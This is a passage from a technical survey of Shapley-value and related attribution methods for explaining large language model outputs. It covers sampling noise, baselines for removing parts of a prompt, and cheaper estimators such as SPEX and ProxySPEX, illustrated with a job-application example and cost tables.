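When a model samples its answers, the payoff of a coalition can change from run to run. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can avoid some of this variation by explaining an answer the model has already written. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score each prompt token by comparing the probability of a fixed response when that token is known with its probability when the token could be anything.

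The researchers still have to decide which response to explain. For sampled responses, they ran each prompt 500 times and took the most frequent result. This is reasonable for short answers, but a 200-token assessment may never come out the same way twice. If 60% of the assessments of Emma recommend an interview, a precise explanation of one that doesn't recommend it could mislead the employer about the usual result.

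With text-only access, the model has to answer again for every coalition, and the sampling noise enters the Shapley values themselves. Naudot and colleagues worked out what this does to the axioms. For a prompt with only two parts, experience ($E$) and leadership ($L$), the Shapley values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_E&=\tfrac12[v(E)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(E,L)-v(L)],\\
\phi_L&=\tfrac12[v(L)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(E,L)-v(E)].
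\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines cancels $v(E)$ and $v(L)$, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves $v(E,L)-v(\varnothing)$, as efficiency requires. The same cancellation works for any number of parts, provided each coalition has the same payoff wherever it appears.

Now suppose the payoff is 1 if an assessment recommends an interview and 0 if not, and the software generates a new assessment each time a payoff appears in the formula. The full prompt yields a recommendation both times, and the empty prompt and leadership alone never do. Experience alone yields a recommendation in the calculation of $\phi_E$ but, by chance, not in the calculation of $\phi_L$. Experience then scores 1 and leadership 0.5, for a total of 1.5, although the payoff rose only from 0 to 1 from the empty prompt to the full prompt.

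Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it throughout. For a three-part prompt, this also cuts the number of model runs from 24 to 8. In the example, if the stored assessment for experience alone recommends an interview, experience scores 1 and leadership 0. If it does not, each scores 0.5. The scores sum correctly either way, but a single random answer determines whether leadership gets half the credit or none. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot detect this. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model seem less random than it is.

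The other axioms guarantee less than their names suggest. Naudot and colleagues show that a part scores zero if adding it never changes the observed payoffs, and that two parts score the same if their observed effects match. But under random sampling, a part with no real effect will often seem to have one. If the model happens to recommend an interview for the name alone and not for the empty prompt, Emma's name can receive credit even if it has no real effect. Storing the answers doesn't remove this error, because the axioms then hold for the stored payoffs and not for the model's typical behaviour.

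A better remedy is to run each coalition many times and average the payoffs. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging alone does not restore efficiency if the software draws a new set of answers each time the formula needs a coalition. Storing the average solves both problems, because the scores then add up and the noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. It may still take many runs. In the job example, the probabilities of a recommendation were 0.50 with experience alone and 0.40 with leadership alone. With just these two parts, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between those probabilities, 0.10. If the employer estimates each from 100 runs, the standard error of the difference is

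$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.6}{100}}=0.07.$$

The difference is less than one and a half standard errors, so 100 runs of each prompt would not reliably show which phrase matters more. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

Naudot and colleagues also tested their variants on GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the model lists of symptoms, asked for the likely disease and used embedding similarity to the original answer as the payoff. They compared the results with reference Shapley values computed from fresh answers. The version with stored answers stayed close to this reference however many symptoms the prompt contained, while leave-one-out's agreement with it fluctuated. The test provides little evidence about more random settings, since the temperature was only 0.2 and the reference values themselves contained sampling noise.

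### Scores for every word of a long answer

A single score for each part of the prompt can hide where in a long answer that part had its effect. If "led a team" makes a sentence about leadership more likely and a sentence about technical skill less likely, the two effects may cancel in the total. Researchers can separate them by computing scores for each output token, which gives a matrix with one row per part of the prompt and one column per output token.

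If the payoff is log-probability, a part's score for the whole answer is the sum of its row, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and Shapley values are linear. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to compare MExGen with the SHAP library's text method, which scores each output token separately. The employer could likewise add up only the columns for the sentence that makes the recommendation.

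Such a partial sum can understate a phrase's influence, because each column holds all the earlier words fixed. Suppose Emma's assessment begins by describing her as an experienced leader and ends by recommending an interview. Deleting "led a team" from the prompt may barely change the probability of the final sentence, since the opening has already supplied the same information. The phrase would then score close to zero for the recommendation, even if the model would not have written that opening or recommended her without the phrase. To include this indirect effect, the employer has to have the model write new assessments and measure how often they recommend an interview, which makes the result subject to sampling noise.

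### When the prompt includes an image

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt together. A model asked for the colour of a green banana in a photograph may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure this tendency, which it calls language prior bias. It assigns the values to regions of the image and tokens of the question, and keeps the instructions about how to answer fixed.

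Their payoff is unusual because it compares each answer with the one the model would give without the image. For a coalition $S$, it is

$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{text}}\,\|\,p_S),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{text}}$ holds the answer probabilities from the text alone, $p_S$ holds those for the coalition and $p_\varnothing$ those with every part removed. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A part gets a positive score if it tends to move the answer towards the text-only answer, and a negative score if it tends to move it away. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. The scores then combine into one number per question, which is high when the words move the model towards its text-only answer and the image does little to counteract them.

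Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on images that contradict common sense, each paired with a statement for the model to judge true or false. When they sorted 7,578 answers into ten equal groups by bias score, accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest group to 15% in the highest. The rank correlation between bias score and correctness was −0.568. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias score than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time.

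Part of this success comes from the images, which contradict common sense, so an answer close to the text-only one is usually wrong. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the corresponding figure for one of the models was about 63–64%, compared with 50% for chance. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this, because many mistakes on such photographs have other causes. They also note that a high score can be appropriate, as when the question is which colour people associate with stop signs.

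Two interventions provide more direct evidence that the score measures something that affects accuracy. Training eight models to lower the score raised their average accuracy on the common-sense test by 4.5 percentage points compared with otherwise identical training, although one model became slightly less accurate. In the other experiment, a search for instructions that lowered the score corrected 113 of one model's 374 wrong answers, while a fixed neutral instruction corrected seven. This result is harder to interpret because the search covered only wrong answers to true-or-false questions, where any change of answer counts as a correction. A fuller test would also count how many right answers the search made wrong.

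All these tests used true-or-false or yes-or-no questions. For longer answers, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues propose a matrix with a column for each output token and a bias score for each position. The added columns take little extra computation, because the model can process the finished answer in one pass and return the probabilities at every position. They suggest that a rising bias score would show that the model started by describing the image and then shifted to writing whatever text usually comes next.

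They have not yet tested this on open-ended answers, and a rising score could have another cause. The text-only comparison at each position includes the words the model has already written with the image in view. Once an answer has mentioned a green banana, even a model without the image can continue sensibly about it. The later words would then be close to the text-only prediction and could score as biased, although they describe the image correctly.

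## What does it mean to remove part of a prompt?

Before running any coalition, a researcher has to decide where each part of the prompt begins and ends, and what, if anything, to replace an absent part with. In the job example, the parts were whole phrases, and absent phrases were deleted without replacement. Other choices could have produced different scores for the same model and prompt.

### The size of a part

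A part can be as small as a token, but token boundaries differ between models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. Token scores for these two models would describe different parts, so Qin and colleagues score words instead.

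Splitting one part of a prompt can also change the scores of the others. When each phrase was a single part, "five years' experience" scored 0.25 and "led a team" scored 0.15. Suppose the employer splits the first phrase into "five years'" and "experience", and neither half has any effect without the other. Each half then scores 0.117, and "led a team" rises to 0.167. Its score rises because the overlap of 0.10 between the two original phrases is divided among three parts instead of two, so a third of the overlap is subtracted from its score instead of half.

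Negation causes more trouble. Suppose the employer writes that Emma "has not led a team", and this lowers the probability of a recommendation from 0.50 to 0.45. As a single part, the phrase scores −0.05. If "not" is a separate part, one coalition drops it and keeps the rest, so the model reads that Emma has led a team. Suppose the probability for that coalition is 0.60, and that a stray "not" has no effect by itself. The Shapley values are

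$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{not}}&=\tfrac12(0.50-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.45-0.60)=-0.075,\\
\phi_{\text{has led a team}}&=\tfrac12(0.60-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.45-0.50)=0.025.
\end{aligned}$$

The calculation is correct and the scores still sum to −0.05, but half of the calculation concerns a claim the employer never made. The phrase "has led a team" now counts in Emma's favour, although she has not led one.

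Qin and colleagues measure these joint effects directly, as the part of the payoff that appears only when every word in a group is present. Their simplest example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, a meaning neither word has alone. In a multiple-choice question about which animal does NOT lay eggs, they found that an interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" supported the correct answer, dogs, with a strength of 0.52. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template changed that strength to −0.06. A single score for "NOT" would include a share of this effect, even though the effect also depends on three other words and the template's capitalization.

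Sentences and whole documents avoid most of these problems, but one score for a long document does not show which passage mattered. Other features a person might want to score, such as a formal tone, run through the whole prompt and have no boundaries in the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model trained on text labeled with over 33,000 named concepts, from broad topics to aspects of style. The logit of each output token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, from others that the model learned without labels, and from a remainder, so a concept can be scored without deleting any words. The score shows which concepts were active inside the model, but not which words in the prompt activated them, and it requires a model with this design.

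### Scoring requirements in code prompts

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts into parts that match how programmers read a task. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, uses GPT-4.1-mini to split a request for code into separate requirements without changing the wording. For code summarisation tasks, a parser splits the code into its main statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes some of these parts, runs the model again and measures how similar the new output is to the original one.

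Using a language model to choose the parts adds another source of variation. Over ten runs on each of 1,140 prompts, the model produced a prompt's most common split 86% of the time on average. It split at least half the prompts the same way every time, but for the least stable prompt it produced the most common split only twice. On 400 prompts that a person had also split, the model's error rate was 0.12, compared with 0.26 for a rule that cuts at the end of each sentence.

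To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the sentence should have received no credit. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave it 1% to 5% of the total credit on average. TokenSHAP, which scores individual tokens, gave it 4% to 10%, and random scores gave it 16% to 19%. In a harder version, the inserted text was a requirement from another prompt. FeatureSHAP gave it 1% to 4%, and TokenSHAP gave it 5% to 12%.

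These results show that FeatureSHAP rarely credits irrelevant text, but not that it ranks the relevant parts correctly. Leave-one-out would always give the inserted text a score of zero on the same test, because the output is identical with and without it. On the harder version, GPT-5-mini did about as well as FeatureSHAP by reading the prompt and output and guessing the scores. Vitale and colleagues point out that it could identify the inserted text from its meaning, without any evidence of how the model being explained behaved.

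They also surveyed 37 people from their academic networks, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven industry professionals. Each person looked at six examples with the important parts highlighted, and rated whether the highlights marked the most important parts and whether they were useful. The median rating was 4 out of 5 on both questions, although one example had a median of 3 on the first. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Like the MExGen survey, this one measures what people find convincing rather than what the model relied on.

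### Prompts with holes

FeatureSHAP deletes the part, which moves every later token to a new position and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by leaving the token in place and blocking attention to it, so the model can't draw information from that position. Other researchers set the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. An auditor can also replace the part with a mask symbol, which keeps the position, or with other fluent text. Blocking attention and zeroing embeddings require access to the model's internals, so an auditor with text-only access has to use deletion or replacement.

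Most language models learn from ordinary text, which does not have words missing at random. A prompt with words removed may therefore be out of distribution, or unlike the model's training text. If "five years' experience" becomes a row of mask symbols, the model might respond that the application is damaged. Experience would then get a high score even if the model gives it no weight when assessing applicants.

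Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removal produces such inputs. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model: one trained further on the classification task and one off-the-shelf version that follows general instructions. They used attribution methods to identify the most important tokens in sentences from film reviews, then removed 10% to 50% of the tokens in each sentence. In one condition, a second language model, the editor, filled the gaps with words intended to reverse the review's verdict. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges in the table cover three attribution methods and, for rewriting, three editors.

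| Replacement | Out of distribution, task-trained model | Out of distribution, off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Rewriting by an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The low figures for the task-trained model fit earlier evidence that such training makes a model less sensitive to unusual language. For the off-the-shelf version, which is closer to the assistants that most people use, the choice of replacement also changed which attribution methods looked best. The three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, but the rankings from the other replacements agreed poorly. With the task-trained model, all the replacements produced similar rankings, which suggests that damaged text caused the disagreement in the off-the-shelf model.

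Part of the editors' advantage comes from the measure, since one language model usually writes sentences to which another assigns high probability. An improbable sentence also doesn't necessarily make a model's output unreliable. The disagreement between rankings is stronger evidence of a problem, though it comes from one small model and from classification tasks. It is still a reason to treat Qin and colleagues' results with caution, because they used mask symbols with all 50 of the open-weight models they studied.

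Later experiments show that the problem is hard to avoid but does not overturn every result. In tests on image models, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the baselines that remove information most effectively also push images out of distribution fastest. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeats a comparison of attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models, using padding tokens (filler) instead of zero embeddings. Its own methods kept their ranking relative to the others. Both replacements are artificial, so using fluent text could still have given a different result.

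Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested SHAP scores on pairs of statements, each made by changing a few words in an illogical statement to make it logical. When a model judged both versions correctly, the changed words had to account for the difference in its judgments. SHAP gave those words a higher average score than the rest in only 12% of the logical versions. Activation patching, which copies internal states from a run on one version into a run on the other, ranked them higher in nearly 95% of cases.

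Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's failure to the unnatural word combinations it creates. But their test favours patching, because the two versions of a statement differ only at the changed words, while SHAP compares a statement with incomplete versions of itself. Part of the gap between the methods may come from this difference rather than from the unnatural text.

### Three remedies and their costs

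Rewriting keeps the prompt fluent but brings in another model's assumptions. ReAGent, a method that Shilpika and colleagues describe, replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that the alternatives come from a second language model, RoBERTa, which adds computation. If such a model fills a gap before "led a team", it may write "ten years' experience", because people who lead teams tend to be experienced. The assessment would then hardly change, so experience could score near zero even if it matters. Conditional replacement has the same problem with tabular data.

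Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editors have a different bias because they are meant to reverse the model's answer. If a new word reverses it, we learn that a change at that position can alter the decision, but not how much the original word contributed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may succeed by exploiting a shortcut in the model under test.

Another remedy is to blur a token instead of removing it. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to one token's embedding at a time. For each token, they search for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They then take the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$, and apply it to every token in turn. The score of token $i$ is

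$$s_i=p(x)-p\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original prediction and $x^{(i)}$ is the prompt with noise of size $k_{\min}$ on token $i$.

The limit on the noise matters. Yeo and colleagues found that noise without a limit made a model almost equally likely to give either of two answers, whereas replacing the relevant words reversed which answer was more likely. In Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tests on short factual sentences, removing the limit lowered Noiser's average faithfulness score from 1.81 to 1.09. A score of zero is no better than random, and the best of nine other methods scored 0.59. Noiser also scored highest for all six models on all three tasks.

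Those faithfulness tests randomly blank out tokens, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. Huang and Chan show that this can favour a method whose scores are high on average, because the scores determine how much of the prompt is kept. Noiser did worse than removing one token at a time in a different test, where a larger model had to guess the original answer from only the highest-scoring half of the words. The larger model succeeded with 45% of Noiser's selections and 51% of the other method's. Noiser also requires access to embeddings. Blurring a token slightly measures how sensitive the model is to it, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out.

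Madsen and colleagues instead change how the model learns. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct text after a random share of its tokens has been replaced with a mask symbol. It therefore learns to treat the symbol as a sign that information is missing at that position. To score the input, they apply Integrated Gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline instead of zeros. The model has seen this baseline in training, but the method also evaluates it on blends of the mask and the real token, which do not occur in training.

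The main drawback is that someone has to train a suitable model. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap is modest for a developer starting afresh, but the approach does not help an auditor who has to examine an existing commercial model.

### The question behind each baseline

Even if every altered prompt were in distribution, the baselines would not be interchangeable, because each compares the original prompt with a different alternative.

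| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | What would the model do if the prompt had never mentioned this? |
| Mask symbol, model trained with masks | What would it do if it knew something was here but not what? |
| Mask symbol, ordinary model | How does it respond to an unfamiliar symbol here? |
| Blocked attention or zero embedding | What happens if this position supplies no usable information? |
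| Bounded noise | How sensitive is the prediction to a slight blurring of this token? |
| Fluent replacement | What would the model do if the prompt contained this other text instead? |

Deletion works in the job example because each phrase is one item in a list of facts, so the prompt still reads normally without it. It would not read normally if the employer deleted single tokens. To test whether five years' experience counts for more than one year's, the employer should replace the phrase with "one year's experience" and report that wording alongside the score.

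## How can long prompts be attributed at a bearable cost?

With three facts about Emma Clarke, the employer can run all eight coalitions. Each extra part doubles that number, so a reference letter of 20 sentences has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, coalitions. Each coalition needs at least one call to the model. Researchers therefore run a small share of the coalitions and estimate the scores from those, which always requires an assumption about the coalitions they did not run.

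### Random orders and nearby sentences

The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. One order of 20 sentences takes 21 prompts, from the empty letter to the full one. All orders share the first and last prompt, so 100 orders take 1,902 prompts. If a sentence's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.10, its score has a standard error of 0.01 after 100 orders, and halving that error takes 400 orders. TokenSHAP, a method from 2024, applied random sampling to the tokens of a prompt, although it draws coalitions rather than orders. Naudot and colleagues call it unstable because a second run draws a different sample and can return different scores.

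Pairing makes a sample go further. For every coalition in the sample, the researcher also runs its complement, which contains exactly the parts that the first one lacks. Experiments had shown that this helps, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. The Shapley value depends only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. In the job example, where the name adds nothing, the score for experience is half the difference between the full and empty prompts plus half the difference between the two phrases alone:

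$$\tfrac12(0.60-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.50-0.40)=0.25.$$

Anything that adds equally to the values of a coalition and its complement has no effect on the Shapley scores. Sampling the two together cancels it out, whereas ordinary sampling leaves it in the estimate as noise.

L-Shapley, one of the methods in MExGen, saves calls by assuming that a sentence interacts only with its neighbours. To score sentence 10 with a radius of two, it removes combinations of sentences 8 to 12 and keeps the rest of the letter. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of sentences. But suppose sentence 2 praises a project that Emma led and sentence 17 mentions that her manager cancelled it. L-Shapley never removes both at once, so it measures the effect of the praise only in letters that also report the cancellation.

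Naudot and colleagues use a window that moves along the prompt one part at a time. At each position they compute Shapley values for the parts inside the window and keep everything outside it, then average each part's scores over the windows that contain it. A window of one part is equivalent to leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the ordinary Shapley value. For 20 sentences, a window of three has 18 positions with eight coalitions each, or 144 evaluations. Overlapping windows repeat some prompts, so storing the answers would reduce this to 76.

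The window's scores can violate efficiency and symmetry. Naudot and colleagues prove this with four parts, $a$ to $d$, and a window of two. The payoff is 1 for $\{a,b\}$, 1 for $\{b,c\}$, 2 for all four parts, and 0 for every other coalition. They report scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 5/4. That calculation removes the parts outside the window. Their algorithm keeps those parts, and so gives scores of 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, which sum to 13/4. Neither total equals the full payoff of 2, and both calculations score $a$ above $c$ although the two are interchangeable.

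Naudot and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on prompts containing four to ten symptoms. Running time grew exponentially for the full calculation and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and a window of three. The window ranked between leave-one-out and the version with stored answers in how consistently it agreed with the full Shapley values. Naudot and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy may be small relative to the savings. However, their evidence covers prompts of at most ten parts, and a list of symptoms has none of the long-range references that a letter or report can contain.

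### Sentences first, then words

If each of the letter's 20 sentences has 15 words, scoring all 300 words at ten calls per part would take 3,000 calls. MExGen scores larger units first and then splits only the most important ones. Scoring the 20 sentences takes 200 calls. If the researcher then splits three of them into words, the second round covers 45 words and 17 whole sentences, which takes another 620 calls. TextGenSHAP, from 2023, also worked from large units to small ones. A sentence whose words have opposite effects can score near zero in the first round, in which case the researcher never splits it.

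Readers may not gain much from word-level detail. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners, participants showed no significant preference between scores for sentences alone and scores for a mixture of sentences and smaller units.

MExGen's other main method, C-LIME, fits a linear equation to prompts that each lack only a few parts. It might use ten prompts per part, while LIME's default is thousands regardless of length. C-LIME came first or joint first in four of five combinations of model and dataset, and L-Shapley won the fifth, in the same kind of deletion test that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used to compare payoffs. Leave-one-out needs only one call per part plus one for the full prompt, and it reached 86% to 98% of the best result. The methods that need more calls may add little to a rough ranking of the most important sentences.

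### Surrogates

C-LIME's equation is an example of a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the payoff from a list of which parts are present. ContextCite, from 2024, uses a surrogate that is also sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. It relies on a form of regression called LASSO, which chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\Bigl(v(S)-w_0-\sum_{i}w_i z_i(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|,$$

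where the first sum runs over the sampled coalitions, $z_i(S)$ is 1 if coalition $S$ contains part $i$ and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes small coefficients exactly zero. If only a few sentences affect the answer, a modest sample is enough to find them. If many sentences each have a small effect, LASSO may drop most of them.

These coefficients are generally not Shapley values, but like them they leave no room for interactions.

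### Two sentences that matter only together

Suppose a model is asked where the director of a film was born. One sentence in the source names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. The payoff is 1 if both sentences are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Two sentences that each added 0.5 independently would have the same scores, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether deleting one sentence would halve the payoff or reduce it to zero.

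*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" alone changes the model's prediction to negative. Scoring groups of parts as well as single parts could fix this, but a prompt with 100 parts has more than 79 million groups of up to five. Earlier methods that score groups could handle only about 20 parts.

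SPEX writes the payoff as a Fourier expansion, a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of parts $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

A group's coefficient is added if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of the group's members and subtracted if it contains an odd number. In the film example, the empty group has a coefficient of 1/4, each of the two sentences has −1/4, and the pair has 1/4. With both sentences present, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. With only one, it is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. If the source has 20 sentences and only these two matter, the other 1,048,572 coefficients are zero.

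The expansion also makes clear what Shapley values leave out. Part $i$ has the Shapley value

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|},$$

where the sum covers the groups that contain $i$ and have an odd number of members. Each sentence scores −2 × (−1/4) = 0.5, and the pair's coefficient does not enter the calculation at all.

SPEX chooses its masks by a fixed pattern so that it can find the few large coefficients without computing them all. Each set of masks sorts the coefficients into bins and gives only the total of each bin. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain just one large one. SPEX then shifts the masks in known ways. Each shift either reverses the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts belong to its group. SPEX identifies the group by decoding the resulting sequence of signs with an error-correcting code,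 of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other bins, which may leave another large one on its own, and repeats the process.

SPEX extends the search to about 1,000 parts. Kang and colleagues report that it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score parts separately. But it needs about 20,000 model calls for a prompt with 100 parts.

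### Finding interactions with decision trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of calls to about a tenth by using a regularity in how language models combine information. When a group of parts has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. To test this, they took each group with one of the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time, and checked whether the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, it was more than 80% of the time. The film example fits the pattern, because both single sentences have coefficients as large as the pair's.

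ProxySPEX starts with random masks, runs the model on each one and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the payoffs. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the film example, the average payoff is 0.5 when the sentence naming the director is present and 0 when it is absent, so a tree can split the data on that sentence first. In the branch where it is present, the payoff depends entirely on the birthplace sentence, so the tree splits on that next. The path through both splits represents the interaction. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks.

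The method can miss an interaction between sentences if no smaller subset of those sentences has an effect. If the payoff is 1 when exactly one of two sentences is present and 0 otherwise, the average payoff is 0.5 whether a given sentence is present or absent, so splitting on either one alone does not improve a tree's predictions.

Butler and colleagues tested inputs with 60 to 512 parts and measured faithfulness as

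$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average payoff. A score of 1 means perfect prediction on new masks, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO on average across the datasets. In one experiment, they used $8n\log_2 n$ masked prompts to find the parts whose removal changed the output most, and ProxySPEX's choices had over 20% more influence than LASSO's. For the questions with 64 to 128 sentences of source text, this budget comes to between about 3,100 and 7,200 calls. The same formula gives about 690 for 20 sentences, though they did not test prompts that short.

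In the film example, the best additive surrogate has an $R^2$ of 2/3 even though the two sentences matter only together, so a fairly high score can hide a complete dependence between two parts. $R^2$ is also a poor test of Shapley values, which Butler and colleagues say can score below zero on it. Random masks remove about half of a long prompt, while the Shapley weights favor prompts that are nearly full or nearly empty, so a low $R^2$ on random masks does not mean that the Shapley values are wrong.

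### Estimators from 2026

ProxySPEX can also supply Shapley values by computing them exactly for its surrogate. Fumagalli and colleagues note that these values can remain biased however many calls the researcher makes, because the surrogate may never match the model. Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX only to choose which groups to include. It then fits a regression to the differences between complementary coalitions, and its estimates converge on the true Shapley values as the number of coalitions grows. With about 100 calls per part, OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 methods across eight benchmarks. On the only language benchmark, which had 14 parts, another method, RegressionMSR, had a lower error.

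Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct the bias by splitting the problem in two:

$$\phi(v)=\phi(\hat v)+\phi(v-\hat v).$$

Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions. It estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. This correction reliably improves scores for single parts, but for interactions its sampling error grows quickly with the number of parts. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, which would include the 20-sentence letter.

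All these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the scores as much as possible. An earlier adaptive method took so long over each choice that estimation could take days. ShapleyOG cuts this overhead by up to three orders of magnitude. For the same total computing time, it beat the fixed schemes when each model call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough. A language model usually takes longer than that to write a paragraph, so the method looks well suited to text. But an auditor using a commercial service can send hundreds of fixed prompts at once, whereas ShapleyOG has to wait for each pair of answers before choosing the next, so it may not save time even if it needs fewer calls.

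### A worked estimate

Prices differ between models, so take round figures of \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens as an illustration. Suppose each call reads 500 tokens and writes a 200-token assessment. It then costs \$0.001 for the input and \$0.002 for the output. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which the provider bills as output, the cost rises from \$0.003 to \$0.053. For a letter of 20 sentences, with one run per prompt, the totals are:

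| Method | Calls | Short answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | \$0.06 | \$1.11 |
| Window of three | 144 | \$0.43 | \$7.63 |
| Ten calls per part | 200 | \$0.60 | \$10.60 |
| ProxySPEX formula | 690 | \$2.07 | \$36.57 |
| 100 calls per part | 2,000 | \$6.00 | \$106.00 |
| All coalitions | 1,048,576 | \$3,146 | \$55,575 |

With sampling noise, random coalitions can give more precise scores than leave-one-out for the same number of calls. Suppose the payoff is whether the assessment recommends an interview, which happens about half the time. With 100 runs of each prompt, a leave-one-out score again has a standard error of 0.07, and the whole letter takes 2,100 calls. If the employer instead runs 2,100 random coalitions once each, about half of them contain any given sentence. Comparing the roughly 1,050 runs with the sentence to the 1,050 without it gives a standard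 error of about 0.02, because every call provides evidence about all 20 sentences. However, the coalition design measures a sentence's average effect across random versions of the letter rather than the effect of deleting it from the full one.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes prefix caching, which avoids some of the input cost. The software stores its computations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them for any prompt that begins the same way, so an auditor should benefit from placing the fixed instructions before the letter. In the estimate above, though, input accounts for only a third of the cost of a short answer and 2% of the cost with reasoning. The paper also saves money by using smaller models, but an auditor's results would then describe the smaller model rather than the one being audited. A researcher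 with access to log-probabilities can score the original answer instead of paying for new ones.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Methods that use a model's internals avoid running thousands of coalitions, but many explain only one output token at a time. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours to explain a response of 5,000 tokens. Long reasoning also distorts the result. They asked Qwen-3 8B to retrieve facts scattered through a long text and attributed its answers with an existing method. With longer reasoning, the share of credit given to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the proportion of relevant input tokens among the top-ranked 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

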